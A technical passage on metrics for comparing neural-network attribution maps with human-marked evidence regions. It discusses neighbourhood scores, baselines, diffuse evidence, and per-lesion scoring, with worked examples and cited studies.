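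The one-region map's score also rises as the window grows, although the map still misses a whole person. Larger windows give the near person more weight because the fractions around a large block are higher than those around a small one, and squaring them increases the difference. A map can therefore have a high fractions skill score and still miss small pieces of evidence.

#### What counts as a good score

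Forecasters commonly call a forecast useful if its score exceeds (1 + p)/2, where p is the fraction of the area where rain was observed. In the example scene this threshold is 0.525, and the shifted map exceeds it only with a window of nine cells. Antonio and Aitchison criticise the rule because its derivation uses different reference forecasts in the numerator and denominator, and because the threshold doesn't change with window size. Forecasts that score below the threshold can still have considerable skill.

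They propose the random scatter as a baseline instead. If v is the variance of the marked fractions g(i) over the image, its score is

random FSS = 2p² / [2p² + p(1 − p)/w² + v].

With a window of one cell, v is p(1 − p), and the formula reduces to p. The baseline rises with window size because averaging over larger areas makes a random scatter look more even. Unlike a fixed target, this baseline shows that the shifted map is worse than random at three cells and better from five cells upwards, and that the blurred map has hardly any advantage left at nine cells.

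The score also depends on how the image's edges are handled. The scores in the table are for a scene mirrored at its edges, as Antonio and Aitchison prefer. A standard implementation counts everything outside the image as empty, which would raise the shifted map's score at nine cells from 0.60 to 0.66 because one of that map's blocks touches the right edge. The difference would be largest for attribution maps with evidence near the border.

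### Whether smoother maps score higher

Neighbourhood scores reduce the double penalty but don't remove it. Antonio (2026), in *Investigating How the Fractions Skill Score and Brier Divergence Skill Score Reflect*, works out mathematically which errors can improve a forecast's score. The Brier divergence skill score compares the squared error of the neighbourhood fractions with that of a separate reference forecast, such as the long-term average.

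Squared error rewards smoothness. Suppose the evidence is equally likely to be in either of two cells. A map that puts 1 on one cell and 0 on the other has a squared error of 0 if it is right and 2 if it is wrong, or 1 on average. A map that puts 0.5 on both always has an error of 0.5. The second map has the lower expected error even though it never identifies the correct cell.

For the general case, let s be the standard deviation of the fractions in the forecast, S the standard deviation in the observations, and r their correlation. If both have the same mean, the average squared error is

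s² + S² − 2rsS.

This is smallest when s = rS, so with a correlation of 0.5, the best-scoring forecast varies only half as much as the real rain. Antonio's formula for the Brier divergence skill score, with a reference unrelated to the observations, gives 0.50 for a forecast with the correct variation and 0.625 for the smoother one. Smoother forecasts also get a higher fractions skill score in most cases, but at this correlation the gain is only about 0.01.

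Antonio's analysis concerns weather forecasts, but it could apply to attribution maps if researchers average the graded values over neighbourhoods. A smooth Grad-CAM map could then gain an advantage over a sharper map that locates the evidence equally well. This advantage would be much larger under the Brier score than under the fractions skill score. However, Antonio varies smoothness while holding the correlation fixed, and blurring a real attribution map usually changes both. The size of the effect on real maps is unknown.

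With thresholded maps of equal size, the bias should work the other way. A blurred map becomes a few compact regions, whose neighbourhood fractions vary a lot, while a noisy gradient map becomes scattered dots, whose fractions are nearly even. In the example scene, with a window of nine cells, a random scatter scores 0.44, while a map as clustered as the marks but uncorrelated with them would score only 0.30, even though neither has any information about where the evidence is.

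Highlighting too much can also raise the fractions skill score. If the uncorrelated map highlighted 2.4 times as many cells, with the same variation in its fractions, its score would rise from 0.30 to 0.42. Antonio finds that this increase is largest when the correlation is low and the window is of intermediate size, and recommends percentile thresholds, which make the forecast cover the same area as the observed rain. The equivalent for attribution maps is to keep as many pixels as people marked. Highlighting more does not always help, however. The blurred map covers five times the marked area, which limits its score.

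### Structural similarity and spatial efficiency

Other scores combine separate comparisons of the mean, the variation and the correlation. They compare graded maps directly, without a cut-off. Antonio points out that too little variation doesn't improve these scores, at least when the correlation is positive, because the term for variation is best when the two maps vary equally.

Structural similarity, or SSIM, is common in image processing. With m and s for the mean and standard deviation of the attribution map, M and S for those of the human map, and r for their correlation, its usual form is

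SSIM = [2mM / (m² + M²)] × [2sS / (s² + S²)] × r,

apart from small constants that prevent division by zero. Software normally computes it in small windows and averages the results. Computed once over the whole example scene, it gives 0.86 for the one-region map, −0.05 for the shifted map, 0.97 for the stray-cell map and 0.12 for the blurred map. The blurred map does much worse than on correlation alone (0.40), mainly because its mean is five times too high.

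The first two factors depend on the scale of the values, which is a problem for attribution maps because they have no natural unit. Doubling every value in an exact copy of the marks would lower each of these two factors to 0.8 and SSIM to 0.64.

Spatial efficiency, or SPAEF, comes from hydrology and avoids this particular problem:

SPAEF = 1 − √[(r − 1)² + (b − 1)² + (c − 1)²].

Here b is the ratio of the two maps' coefficients of variation (standard deviation divided by mean), and c is the overlap between the histograms of their standardised values. A perfect match scores 1. Multiplying all attribution values by a constant changes none of the terms, so the doubled copy still scores 1. The nearly uniform map with values of 1.01 and 1.00 has a correlation of 1 with the marks, but its SPAEF is about 0 because its coefficient of variation is far smaller than that of the marks.

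The histogram term makes SPAEF a poor choice for yes-or-no marks. A two-valued map has only two standardised values, and whether the values of two such maps fall into the same histogram bins depends on bin width. SPAEF better suits graded human maps, such as gaze maps or the summed outlines of many annotators.

Neuroscientists have used SPAEF in a similar setting. Chericoni, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position*, recorded neurons while people chased prey in a simple video game, and mapped how each neuron's activity varied with the positions of the player and the prey. The maps for the player and the chosen prey had a mean SPAEF of only 0.13, but repeatedly splitting the data in half gave a ceiling of 0.22, so noise alone kept the score far below 1.

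Chericoni and colleagues interpret a SPAEF value of 0 as no relationship between two maps. But 0 implies no correlation only if the other two terms in the formula are perfect, since a positive correlation combined with a mismatch in variation can also produce 0. Researchers who apply SPAEF to attribution maps should therefore report its three terms separately. They could also estimate a ceiling in the same way, by randomly splitting the annotators into two groups and comparing the groups' maps.

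## Evidence spread over much of the image

In the example scene, people marked 5% of the cells, but in some images the evidence covers nearly the whole image. A satellite photograph may show forest from edge to edge, and a disease may discolour a whole leaf. Almost any attribution map has a high relevance mass on such images, so the score carries little information.

### Blurred maps and diffuse evidence

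A map can highlight much of the image because the attribution method smeared a small piece of evidence over its surroundings, as in the blurred map. It can also do so because the evidence is diffuse, with no compact object carrying it. Smearing is an error, while a broad map of diffuse evidence is correct, but the two overlays can look the same.

Suppose a map highlights 300 of the 400 cells in a scene. If the evidence is two people who fill 20 cells, at least 280 of the highlighted cells are wrong. But the same map would be exactly right if the evidence were a forest filling those 300 cells. A metric can distinguish these cases only by using the marks, so it is important that the marks cover the right area.

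Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2024), in *Finding the right XAI method*, may have marked too small a region. They trained networks to recognise the decade of a world temperature map from a climate simulation of 1920–2080. They marked part of the North Atlantic, about 4% of the grid, where cooling is a recognised feature of climate change. Every attribution method scored low, and the high attribution values were spread out. Bommer and colleagues suspect that the region had the wrong size or location. Global warming leaves a signal over much of the temperature map, so a network could recognise the decade without relying mainly on the North Atlantic, and even a faithful attribution map would then score low.

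The opposite mistake is to credit a method for a match that comes from its maps being coarse. A method that always returns broad maps will fit widely spread evidence well, even if the network relied on one small patch.

### What a map made without the model scores

Let p be the area share of the marked region and N the number of pixels. A uniform map has the same value c at every pixel, so its relevance mass is

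(c × pN) / (c × N) = p.

A thresholded map that highlights the whole image has a precision of p and a coverage of 1. Its Dice score is therefore

2 × p × 1 / (p + 1) = 2p / (1 + p).

A map made without any information about where the evidence is gets its best expected Dice score by highlighting the whole image. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) prove this for classifiers in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, and the F1 score has the same formula as Dice. If a map highlights a random fraction k of the pixels, and people marked a fraction p as evidence, the map's expected Dice is 2kp / (k + p), which rises with k.

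| Area share p | Relevance mass of a uniform map | Dice, random half of the image | Dice, whole image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.97 |

A Dice score of 0.9 would be excellent for a small tumour, but for a forest that fills 95% of the image, highlighting the whole image would score higher. Averages over images with marked regions of different sizes are also hard to interpret, because images with large regions raise every method's average, while those with small regions leave more room for methods to differ.

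Ordinary photographs have the same problem when the marks are boxes. Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues computed the relevance mass of several attribution methods and of a uniform map in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* (2019). On ImageNet photographs, the uniform map averaged 0.547 and the attribution methods 0.632–0.714. On Pascal VOC photographs, which contain more small objects, the uniform map averaged 0.322 and the attribution methods 0.403–0.539. Once a box covered more than half the image, all the methods approached a perfect score.

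### Correcting for area share

The simplest remedy is to leave out images with large marked regions. *Restricting the Flow* (2020) uses only ImageNet photographs whose bounding boxes cover less than 33% of the image, which leaves 11,849 images. This works for compact objects, but it removes the images in which evidence could be spread out.

Kohlbrenner and colleagues instead divide relevance mass by the marked region's share of the image area, p, so a uniform map always scores 1. On ImageNet, this moved Guided Backpropagation from second to sixth of nine methods. However, the highest possible score is 1/p, which is 20 for a region that covers 5% of the image and 1.05 for one that covers 95%, so a few very small objects can dominate the average.

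Bommer and colleagues use a correction from weather forecasting that has the same form as kappa:

skill = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

A perfect map scores 1 and a baseline map scores 0, however much of the image the evidence covers. Bommer and colleagues use a map of random values as the baseline, but a uniform map gives nearly the same result for relevance mass.

Neither correction makes scores comparable between images with different marked shares. If the attribution at every marked pixel is four times as strong as at every unmarked one, the relevance mass is 4p / (1 + 3p), where p is the marked share of the image's area.

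| Area share p | Relevance mass | Divided by p | Subtracted and rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.17 | 3.48 | 0.13 |
| 50% | 0.80 | 1.60 | 0.60 |
| 95% | 0.99 | 1.04 | 0.74 |

The contrast between marked and unmarked pixels is the same in every row, but division favours the small region and subtraction favours the large one. The ratio of the mean attribution inside the region to the mean outside would be 4 in all three rows, but it becomes infinite if a map has no attribution outside the region. Division and subtraction are both safe for comparing methods on a single image, because they don't change the order of the scores.

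Subtraction also magnifies small disagreements about the marks. Suppose a second expert outlines the same forest, which covers 95% of the image, but leaves out 5% of the forest. The second outline has a Dice score of 0.974 against the first, exactly the same as highlighting the whole image, so its skill is 0.

If the marks fill the entire image, no correction helps, because every map with any positive attribution has a relevance mass of 1. The baseline is also 1, so the skill formula gives 0/0.

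*Attention IoU* (2025) describes an overlap score for graded maps that stays the same when the map and the marked region grow in proportion. The score was designed for attributes of very different sizes, such as hair and eye colour. But a uniform map stays the same size when the marked region shrinks, so this score needs a baseline too. When the marks fill the image, a uniform map matches them exactly and scores 1.

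### Tests on satellite images

Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, examined how well attribution methods and evaluation scores work on satellite images. Every pixel in these images belongs to a land-cover class, so there is no background, and one class often fills most of the image.

They tested Occlusion, LIME, Grad-CAM, layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT, which explains why a model's output for an image differs from its output for a reference image. The three datasets, BigEarthNet, DeepGlobe and Five Billion Pixels, include reference maps of the land cover at each pixel. They used these maps as the marked regions although, like object silhouettes, the maps involve no judgement about evidence.

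Klotz and colleagues prove that top-K intersection gives every attribution map a score of 1 when one class fills the image. Every pixel then lies in the marked region, including the K pixels with the highest attribution, so the score is always K/K. The same argument applies to relevance rank accuracy.

They then tested the reliability of ten scores by adding noise to the images or to the network's weights. If the noise is too weak to change the prediction, a reliable score should stay about the same and rank the attribution methods in the same order. If the noise changes the prediction, the score should get worse. The final number combines these requirements, and 1 is ideal.

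| Score | What it measures | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Local Lipschitz estimate | Largest change in the map after slight noise | 0.79 |
| Average sensitivity | Average change in the map after slight noise | 0.68 |
| Parameter randomisation | Change in the map's complexity when the network's weights become random | 0.68 |
| Complexity | Entropy of the attribution values | 0.63 |
| Random logit | Similarity to the map for a different class | 0.60 |
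| Iterative removal of features | Fall in the output as important segments disappear | 0.60 |
| Sparseness | Inequality of the attribution values | 0.57 |
| Faithfulness estimate | Correlation between pixels' attribution and the effect of removing them | 0.56 |
| Relevance rank accuracy | Agreement with the marked region | 0.52 |
| Top-K intersection | Agreement with the marked region | 0.51 |

The two agreement scores ranked last. They stayed stable under weak noise but changed too little under strong noise, as expected of scores stuck at 1. This problem was most visible on DeepGlobe, which has the fewest classes per image.

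Klotz and colleagues also scored a map of random values, which shows how little room the agreement scores leave for real methods.

| Dataset | Classes per image | Top-K, random map | Top-K, five methods | Rank accuracy, random map | Rank accuracy, five methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigEarthNet | 2.95 | 0.47 | 0.48–0.50 | 0.42 | 0.43–0.48 |
| DeepGlobe | 1.71 | 0.59 | 0.62–0.74 | 0.37 | 0.44–0.48 |
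| Five Billion Pixels | 2.61 | 0.45 | 0.43–0.48 | 0.41 | 0.45–0.50 |

On Five Billion Pixels, layer-wise relevance propagation had a lower top-K intersection than the random map. Grad-CAM had the highest intersection on all three datasets, with 0.74 on DeepGlobe and 0.50 on BigEarthNet. The random map also scored higher on DeepGlobe than on BigEarthNet, by half as much. When the random map's score is subtracted and the result rescaled, Grad-CAM's skill is 0.37 on DeepGlobe and 0.06 on BigEarthNet.

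A random map should have the same expected value, p, on both agreement scores, so the gap between 0.59 and 0.37 on DeepGlobe presumably comes from how the researchers computed or averaged the scores. The top-K columns are therefore not comparable with the rank-accuracy columns.

Klotz and colleagues acknowledge that the reliability figures don't show that a score measures the right thing. Average sensitivity was among the most reliable scores, yet the random map scored better on it than every real method in two of the three datasets. For agreement scores, Klotz and colleagues recommend accurate pixel-level references and versions of the scores that account for the size of the class.

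### Sparsity scores

Sparsity scores measure how concentrated a map is. The most common one, sparseness, is the Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality. If a(1) to a(N) are the attribution values in ascending order, then

sparseness = [sum over k of (2k − N − 1) × a(k)] / [N × sum of a(k)].

A uniform map has a sparseness of 0, and a map with all its attribution on one pixel scores almost 1. If all highlighted cells have the same value and the rest are zero, the score is 1 minus the highlighted share of the image. In the example scene, the one-region map scores 0.96, the blurred map 0.75, and the shifted map 0.95. An exact copy of the marks also scores 0.95, because the formula does not use the marked region. Sparseness therefore does not measure agreement with the marks, although studies often report it alongside scores that do.

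People may find a concentrated map easier to read when the evidence is a single object. When the evidence is spread over much of the image, a map that covers all of it gets a low sparseness score. Klotz and colleagues show this with an image that is almost entirely forest. The Occlusion map highlights the forest evenly and has a sparseness of 0.08, while the map from layer-wise relevance propagation highlights a small area and scores 0.47. They consider the even map easy to interpret and the compact one misleading, but sparseness ranks the compact map higher.

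The forest's area alone doesn't show which map is more faithful, since a network may recognise a forest from a few patches. The even map may also be partly a result of how occlusion was applied. The window was 50 by 50 pixels on images of 120 by 120, so each window hid 17% of the image. Averaging over overlapping windows of that size would produce a smooth map even if the network relied on one small area.

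### Redundancy and deletion tests

Deletion tests measure the model's response and don't need marks. They may still be a poor alternative when evidence is diffuse, because they compare orders of removal and the order may then hardly matter.

Suppose an image shows nothing but forest. One classifier outputs 1 as long as at least 5% of the pixels show trees, so removing any fifth of the image doesn't change its output. Another classifier outputs the share of pixels that show trees, so removing any fifth lowers its output to 0.8. For both classifiers, a faithful map and random noise get the same result in a deletion test.

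The first classifier's evidence is redundant because many parts of the image carry the same information. Klotz and colleagues show a similar effect on an image of farmland. After they removed the 10% of pixels that Grad-CAM ranked highest, the network's confidence in "agricultural land" was still 0.98. It was 0.64 after they removed half the pixels and 0.31 after they removed 90%.

Redundancy can even make random removal score better than a real attribution map. In *AgroVisNet*, Mandal, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026) trained a network to recognise diseases of radish, potato and pointed gourd from photographs in which the leaf fills most of the frame. They tested maps from Grad-CAM and its variant Grad-CAM++ on 200 images. The deletion score is the area under the curve of the network's confidence as pixels are removed, so lower is better. The insertion test adds pixels back to a blurred image,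 and a higher score is better.

| Order of pixels | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| The two attribution methods | 0.356 and 0.340 | 0.932 and 0.925 |
| Random | 0.225 | 0.902 |

Mandal and colleagues explain that removing a compact region leaves most of the leaf's texture intact. Random removal makes holes all over the leaf, which probably damages the texture everywhere. They regard insertion as more informative here because it tests whether the highlighted region is sufficient for the prediction. That is reasonable for redundant evidence, but random insertion already scored 0.902, which left little room to separate good maps from bad ones.

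The order of removal also matters when an image contains both a large class and a small one. Removing the most important pixels first quickly lowers the output for the small class but hardly affects the large one, so the test favours maps of small classes. Klotz and colleagues found that removing the least important pixels first raised the reliability of one deletion test from 0.64 to 0.75. They recommend this order, with the removed pixels set to the mean colour. Changing the order would not help with the two forest classifiers, because every order gives the same result for them.

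Redundancy also affects attribution methods that hide parts of the image. If no single segment changes the output much, LIME gives all segments nearly equal weight. The resulting map looks diffuse, whether or not the network relied on the whole image.

Hiding all the evidence at once avoids the problem. Kohlbrenner and colleagues covered everything inside the boxes or everything outside them, and the model's output usually fell more when they covered the object. This test shows whether the model relies on the marked region, but it can't show which attribution map is better because it doesn't use them.

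### Scores that remain informative

Reversing the example scene shows which scores still work. The two people now stand in front of a forest, and the question is whether the image shows a forest. The marked region is the other 380 cells, an area share of 95%. The table compares four maps:

- The patch map highlights 20 forest cells.
- The full map highlights the whole image.
- The wide-gap map leaves out both people and 20 forest cells around them.
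- The wrong-gap map leaves out 20 forest cells but highlights both people.

| Map | Relevance mass | Coverage | Dice | Allocation disagreement | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch map | 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0% | 0.05 |
| Full map | 0.95 | 1 | 0.97 | 0% | undefined |
| Wide-gap map | 1 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0% | 0.69 |
| Wrong-gap map | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 10% | −0.05 |

Relevance mass gives the patch map a perfect score, even though that map omits almost all the forest. Dice penalizes the omission but gives the other three maps nearly equal scores, with the full map slightly above the wide-gap map.

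Coverage measures how much of the diffuse evidence a map includes, but a map that includes the whole image gets a perfect score. When the evidence is redundant, low coverage does not indicate an unfaithful map. Coverage also depends on the cut-off. Layer-wise relevance propagation distributes a fixed total, so each pixel in a large region receives less. In an image from Klotz and colleagues, the values reached only 0.02 for farmland but 0.18 for a smaller urban area, so a fixed cut-off of 0.05 would remove all the farmland.

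Allocation disagreement detects the error in the wrong-gap map, which highlights the right number of cells but puts the gaps in the wrong place. The map scores 10%, the highest possible value here because only 20 cells are unmarked. The patch map and the full map both score 0%, so researchers also need to report quantity disagreement, which is 90% for the patch map and 5% for the full map.

Correlation separates the wide-gap map clearly from the others. Inverting both the map and the marks doesn't change it, so it treats a small gap in the evidence like a small piece of evidence. But it is undefined when either the map or the marks have the same value everywhere.

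Graded marks can solve the second problem. Suppose an expert rates the severity of a disease in four equal parts of a leaf as 3, 1, 1 and 1. The marks fill the leaf, but they vary, so correlation can show whether a map follows the severity. Maps with the values 3, 1, 1 and 1 or 1, 0, 0 and 0 both have a correlation of 1 with the marks, because correlation does not change when a constant is added to a map or the map is multiplied by a positive number. The second map leaves out three quarters of the diseased leaf, which only a score such as coverage or shared mass would reveal.

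## Evidence in several separate regions

When the evidence lies in several places, a fair score depends on whether the answer requires all of them or only some. Suppose a scan shows two tumours of equal size, one in each lung, and an attribution map highlights only the left one. The left tumour is enough to answer yes to "Does this scan show a tumour?" but not to "Are there tumours in both lungs?" People would mark the same pixels for both questions, so the map's coverage is 50% either way.

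### Whether the model needs every region

Classifiers can also combine the two tumours in different ways. The table shows the outputs of three classifiers when researchers hide one tumour or both.

| Classifier | Both visible | Left only | Right only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts either tumour | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Needs both tumours | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Uses only the left tumour | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

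Attribution maps don't clearly distinguish a classifier that accepts either tumour from one that needs both. Occlusion, which hides one tumour at a time, gives a blank map for the classifier that accepts either. SHAP, which averages each region's contribution over every order in which the regions could be added, gives each tumour 0.5 for both classifiers.

Philosophers call an outcome causally overdetermined when several causes are present and each would have been enough to produce it, as when several soldiers in a firing squad each fire a fatal shot. In *Contrastive Counterfactual Visual Explanations With Overdetermination*, White, Ngan and colleagues (2021) looked for this in a classifier that detects fluid around the lungs. They generated a healthy-looking version of each X-ray, swapped segments between the two versions, and fitted an equation that predicts the classifier's output from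 the segments present. They counted an X-ray as overdetermined if the equation predicted that at least two segments would each raise the probability of disease above 0.99 on their own. This was true of 17% of the X-rays.

Ordinary photographs also often contain more than one set of regions that is enough for a classifier. Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, divided photographs into 49 patches and searched for minimal sets of patches that preserved at least 90% of a classifier's confidence. They found two or more such sets with no patch in common in 18% of the photographs, and in 31% when the sets could share one patch. The search didn't try every combination, so the true percentages may be higher.

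A faithful map can therefore omit regions that people marked. In *Deep image mining for diabetic retinopathy screening* (2016), for example, researchers trained networks to decide from photographs of the retina whether a patient's diabetic eye disease needed a specialist. At several stages of training, they checked how well the heat maps located different lesions. The networks learned to detect bright lesions first and red ones later. In two of the three networks, the maps became worse at locating bright lesions once the network had learned to detect red ones, even though the classifier was improving. The researchers explain that red lesions are usually enough for the decision.

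Whether a map should show one region or all of them also depends on the kind of explanation it is meant to give. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) defines a sufficient explanation as a minimal set of pixels that preserves the classification when everything else is masked. A complete explanation must also be necessary, meaning that masking it changes the classification. For the classifier that accepts either tumour, the left tumour is a sufficient explanation, but a complete one must include both because masking only the left tumour leaves the classification unchanged.

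### Recording how regions combine

A reference could record the alternatives as a list of sets, each containing regions that together justify the answer. Shitole and colleagues use this structure to describe classifiers, and it would work for human marks too. White and colleagues' artificial images would be a suitable test case. They label an image "diseased" if a large ellipse contains a square and the image also has either a triangle or a small ellipse with a thin outline. If all three features are present, the two alternatives are the square with the triangle and the square with the small ellipse.

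To score a map, one can average the coverage of the regions in each alternative and keep the highest result.

| Highlighted features | Square and triangle | Square and thin ellipse | Best alternative | Average of all three features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square and triangle | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Triangle and thin ellipse | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| All three | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The simple average doesn't distinguish a map that shows enough evidence from one that omits the indispensable square. For precision, pixels in any of the alternatives should count as correct, so that a map doesn't lose points for showing more evidence than necessary.

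Sometimes any k of the regions are enough evidence, as when a diagnosis requires at least k lesions. The score can then be the k-th highest coverage among the regions. In the example scene, the one-region map covers the near person completely and the far person not at all. It scores 1 if either person is enough and 0 if the answer needs both. Averaging the two coverages gives 0.5, which matches neither score.

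Weights can also stop large regions from dominating. If the evidence is two people in an image, giving each person half the weight makes them equally important regardless of size, but it doesn't record whether one of them would be enough evidence alone.

Annotators could supply this information by saying whether they could still answer with certain regions covered. Two regions require only a few such questions, but five have 32 possible combinations. Keeping only the best score across the alternatives also makes success by luck more likely. A random map with an independent 30% chance of hitting each of five lesions has an 83% chance of hitting at least one, so the random baseline must be scored by the same rule as the real maps.

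### Scoring each region separately

When the answer needs every region, pooling the pixels into one score hides missed regions. The map that covers only the near person has a pooled Dice of 0.889. Scoring each region separately gives 1 for the near person and 0 for the far person, for an average of 0.5.

In *Every Component Counts*, Jaus, Seibold and colleagues (2024) measured this difference for networks that outline tumours on whole-body scans. Patients in one dataset had an average of about ten tumours.

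| Network | Pooled Dice | Average over tumours |
|---|---|---|
| nnUNet | 67.5 | 47.4 |
| Swin-UNETR | 54.8 | 38.4 |
| UNETR | 41.6 | 28.0 |
| DynUNet | 33.5 | 30.5 |

UNETR scores higher than DynUNet on pooled Dice but lower when every tumour counts equally. On another dataset, with about two tumours per patient, the two scoring methods gave almost identical results. Scoring regions separately therefore matters most when there are many of them or their sizes differ greatly.

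#### Matching highlighted and marked regions

A per-region score needs a rule for assigning highlighted pixels to marked regions. Jaus and colleagues assign each pixel to the nearest marked region and compute Dice within each resulting territory. This method requires no minimum overlap, and it splits a single blob that covers two regions.

The 2023 BraTS challenges, a series of competitions for outlining brain tumours, divided the prediction into connected pieces instead. LaBella, Baid and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of the BraTS 2023 Intracranial Meningioma Segmentation Challenge*, describe the rule. A marked lesion counts as found if the prediction overlaps it by at least one voxel, and a predicted piece that touches no marked lesion counts as false. The score for a patient is

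lesion-wise Dice = (sum of Dice over the marked lesions) / (found + missed + false lesions).

Panoptic quality, a third score, pairs a predicted region with a marked one only if their IoU exceeds 0.5. It multiplies the average IoU of the pairs by the F1 score for whole regions. A predicted region therefore can't match two separate marked regions, because more than half of it would have to lie inside each.

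| Map | Pooled Dice | Nearest-region Dice | Lesion-wise Dice | Panoptic quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-region map | 0.889 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.667 |
| Shifted map | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stray-cell map | 0.976 | 0.985 | 0.667 | 0.800 |
| Blurred map | 0.333 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0 |

All three per-region scores rank the stray-cell map above the one-region map, but they penalize the stray cell by different amounts. Lesion-wise Dice counts it as a whole false lesion, which lowers the score by a third. Nearest-region Dice hardly changes, because one extra cell makes little difference to the near person's territory. Panoptic quality gives the blurred map 0 because neither of its blocks reaches the required IoU, so this metric is a poor choice for coarse attribution maps.

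Nearest-region Dice does not penalize further false highlights in a region's territory once the map has missed that region, because the Dice there is already 0. *Learning to Look Closer* (2025) reports that training a network to improve the Dice of each lesion raised the average over regions on a BraTS dataset, but produced so many false lesions that the F1 score for detecting whole lesions fell.

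Many studies allow each predicted region to match only one marked region, so the result can depend on how the regions are paired. Suppose blob P overlaps lesion A with an IoU of 0.4 and lesion B with an IoU of 0.3, while blob Q overlaps only lesion A, with an IoU of 0.2. The procedure in *Rethinking Evaluation of Multiple Sclerosis (MS) Lesion Segmentation Models* (2026) takes the best pair first, so it matches P with A and leaves Q and B unmatched. *UnionCE* (2026) instead maximizes the number of pairs with an IoU above 0.1, so it would match P with B and Q with A, and count both lesions as found.

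#### Missed and false regions

An unmatched region gets a Dice of 0, but its boundary distance is undefined, so evaluators have to assign a value. In the BraTS challenge that LaBella and colleagues describe, each missed or false lesion received an HD95 of 374 millimetres. According to *BraTS-PEDs* (2024), this is the distance between opposite corners of the standard brain volume. A patient with one perfectly outlined tumour and one missed tumour would get an average lesion-wise Dice of 0.5 and an average HD95 of 187 millimetres.

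LaBella and colleagues found many patients with a Dice near 0.5 for this reason. The penalty also largely determines the mean distance. For one part of the tumour, the winning team had a median HD95 of about 1 millimetre but a mean of 23.9 millimetres. Such a mean depends more on how often a method misses lesions or marks lesions that aren't there than on how accurately it outlines them.

Whether false regions deserve a penalty depends on the application. The 2024 BraTS task for planning radiotherapy didn't penalise them. *Analysis of the 2024 BraTS Meningioma Radiotherapy Planning Automated Segmentation Challenge* (2024) explains that doctors can easily remove an extra region from the treatment plan. A radiologist who has to check hundreds of false highlights on an attribution map might prefer a penalty.

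Organisers also choose a minimum size for marked regions. The meningioma challenge ignored marked lesions smaller than 50 voxels, but the limit was 2 for brain metastases, which can be tiny, according to *The Brain Tumor Segmentation (BraTS-METS) Challenge 2023* (2023). In the example scene, a minimum of five cells would exclude the far person and give the one-region map a perfect score.

All these rules assume that each connected region is one piece of evidence. Jaus and colleagues argue that this holds for three-dimensional scans, where objects can't hide one another as they do in photographs. But lesions can grow together, and *ConfLUNet* (2025) uses scans in which experts separated such lesions by hand. In photographs, two people hugging form one connected region, and a fence post in front of a cat can divide the visible parts of the cat into two regions. Annotators should therefore number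 the pieces of evidence themselves rather than rely on software to separate them.

#### Free-response ROC curves

Detection studies often use a free-response ROC curve, which doesn't require a single cut-off. It plots the share of marked lesions that a method finds against the average number of false regions per image. To draw the curve from a graded map, researchers divide the map into candidate regions and give each one a confidence. *Fully Automatic Deep Learning Framework for Pancreatic Ductal Adenocarcinoma Detection* uses the highest value in each region as its confidence, and counts the region as a hit if its Dice score with the tumour is at least 0.1.

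Suppose two images contain three marked lesions in total, and the maps have four candidate regions. Two are correct, with confidences of 0.9 and 0.5, and two are false, with confidences of 0.7 and 0.2.

| Cut-off | Lesions found | False regions per image |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 of 3 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 1 of 3 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 2 of 3 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 2 of 3 | 1 |

The number of false regions has no upper limit, so researchers have to choose where the curve ends. *An Ensemble Deep Learning Based Approach for Red Lesion Detection* (2017) averages the share of lesions found at seven points between 1/8 and 8 false regions per image. In the standard version, patients with many lesions count for more. *Lung nodule detection in chest X-rays using synthetic ground-truth data* corrects this with lesion weights that add up to 1 for each patient.

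The retinal study applied this curve to attribution maps and measured the area under it up to ten false regions per image. A perfect score is 1. For the smallest red lesions, layer-wise relevance propagation scored 0.31 on one of the networks, and the researchers' own method scored 0.50. The researchers say that many real lesions were counted as false alarms because the experts had mainly outlined the obvious ones.

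The curve compares confidences across images, so researchers should keep all attribution maps on a common scale. Min-max scaling each map separately gives the strongest region in every image a confidence of 1, even if the original attribution was weak.

### The pointing game with several targets

The ordinary pointing game is a test of whether a map finds any one region. White and colleagues extended it to images with several targets:

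1. Divide the image into 49 squares and average the map's values in each.
2. Go through the squares from the highest average to the lowest. A square that contains part of a target is a hit, and any other square is a miss.
3. Stop when every target has at least one hit.
4. Divide the hits by the total number of hits and misses.

The example scene divides into 25 squares of 4 by 4 cells. The near person occupies parts of four squares, and the far person occupies part of one. The table shows averages over random orders of tied squares.

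| Map | Ordinary pointing game | Several targets |
|---|---|---|
| One-region map | 1 | 0.41 |
| Shifted map | 0 | 0.29 |
| Stray-cell map | 0.95 | 1 |
| Blurred map | 0.20 | 1 |

The new version detects that the one-region map has missed the far person. After four hits on the near person, every remaining square has a value of zero, so it takes ten misses on average to reach the far person. But the squares are too coarse to reveal blur. All five squares that contain people have the highest possible value in the blurred map, so the game ends without a miss. The shifted map gets two immediate hits, although none of its highlighted cells are marked, because some of them share a square with the near person.

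Large targets also inflate the score. Suppose a map ranks every square of one lesion first, then nine empty squares, then a second lesion that fits in a single square. If the first lesion covers 20 squares, the score is 21/30, or 0.70. If it covers only one square, the score is 2/11, or 0.18, although the map makes the same nine mistakes. Counting only the first hit on each target would remove this effect.

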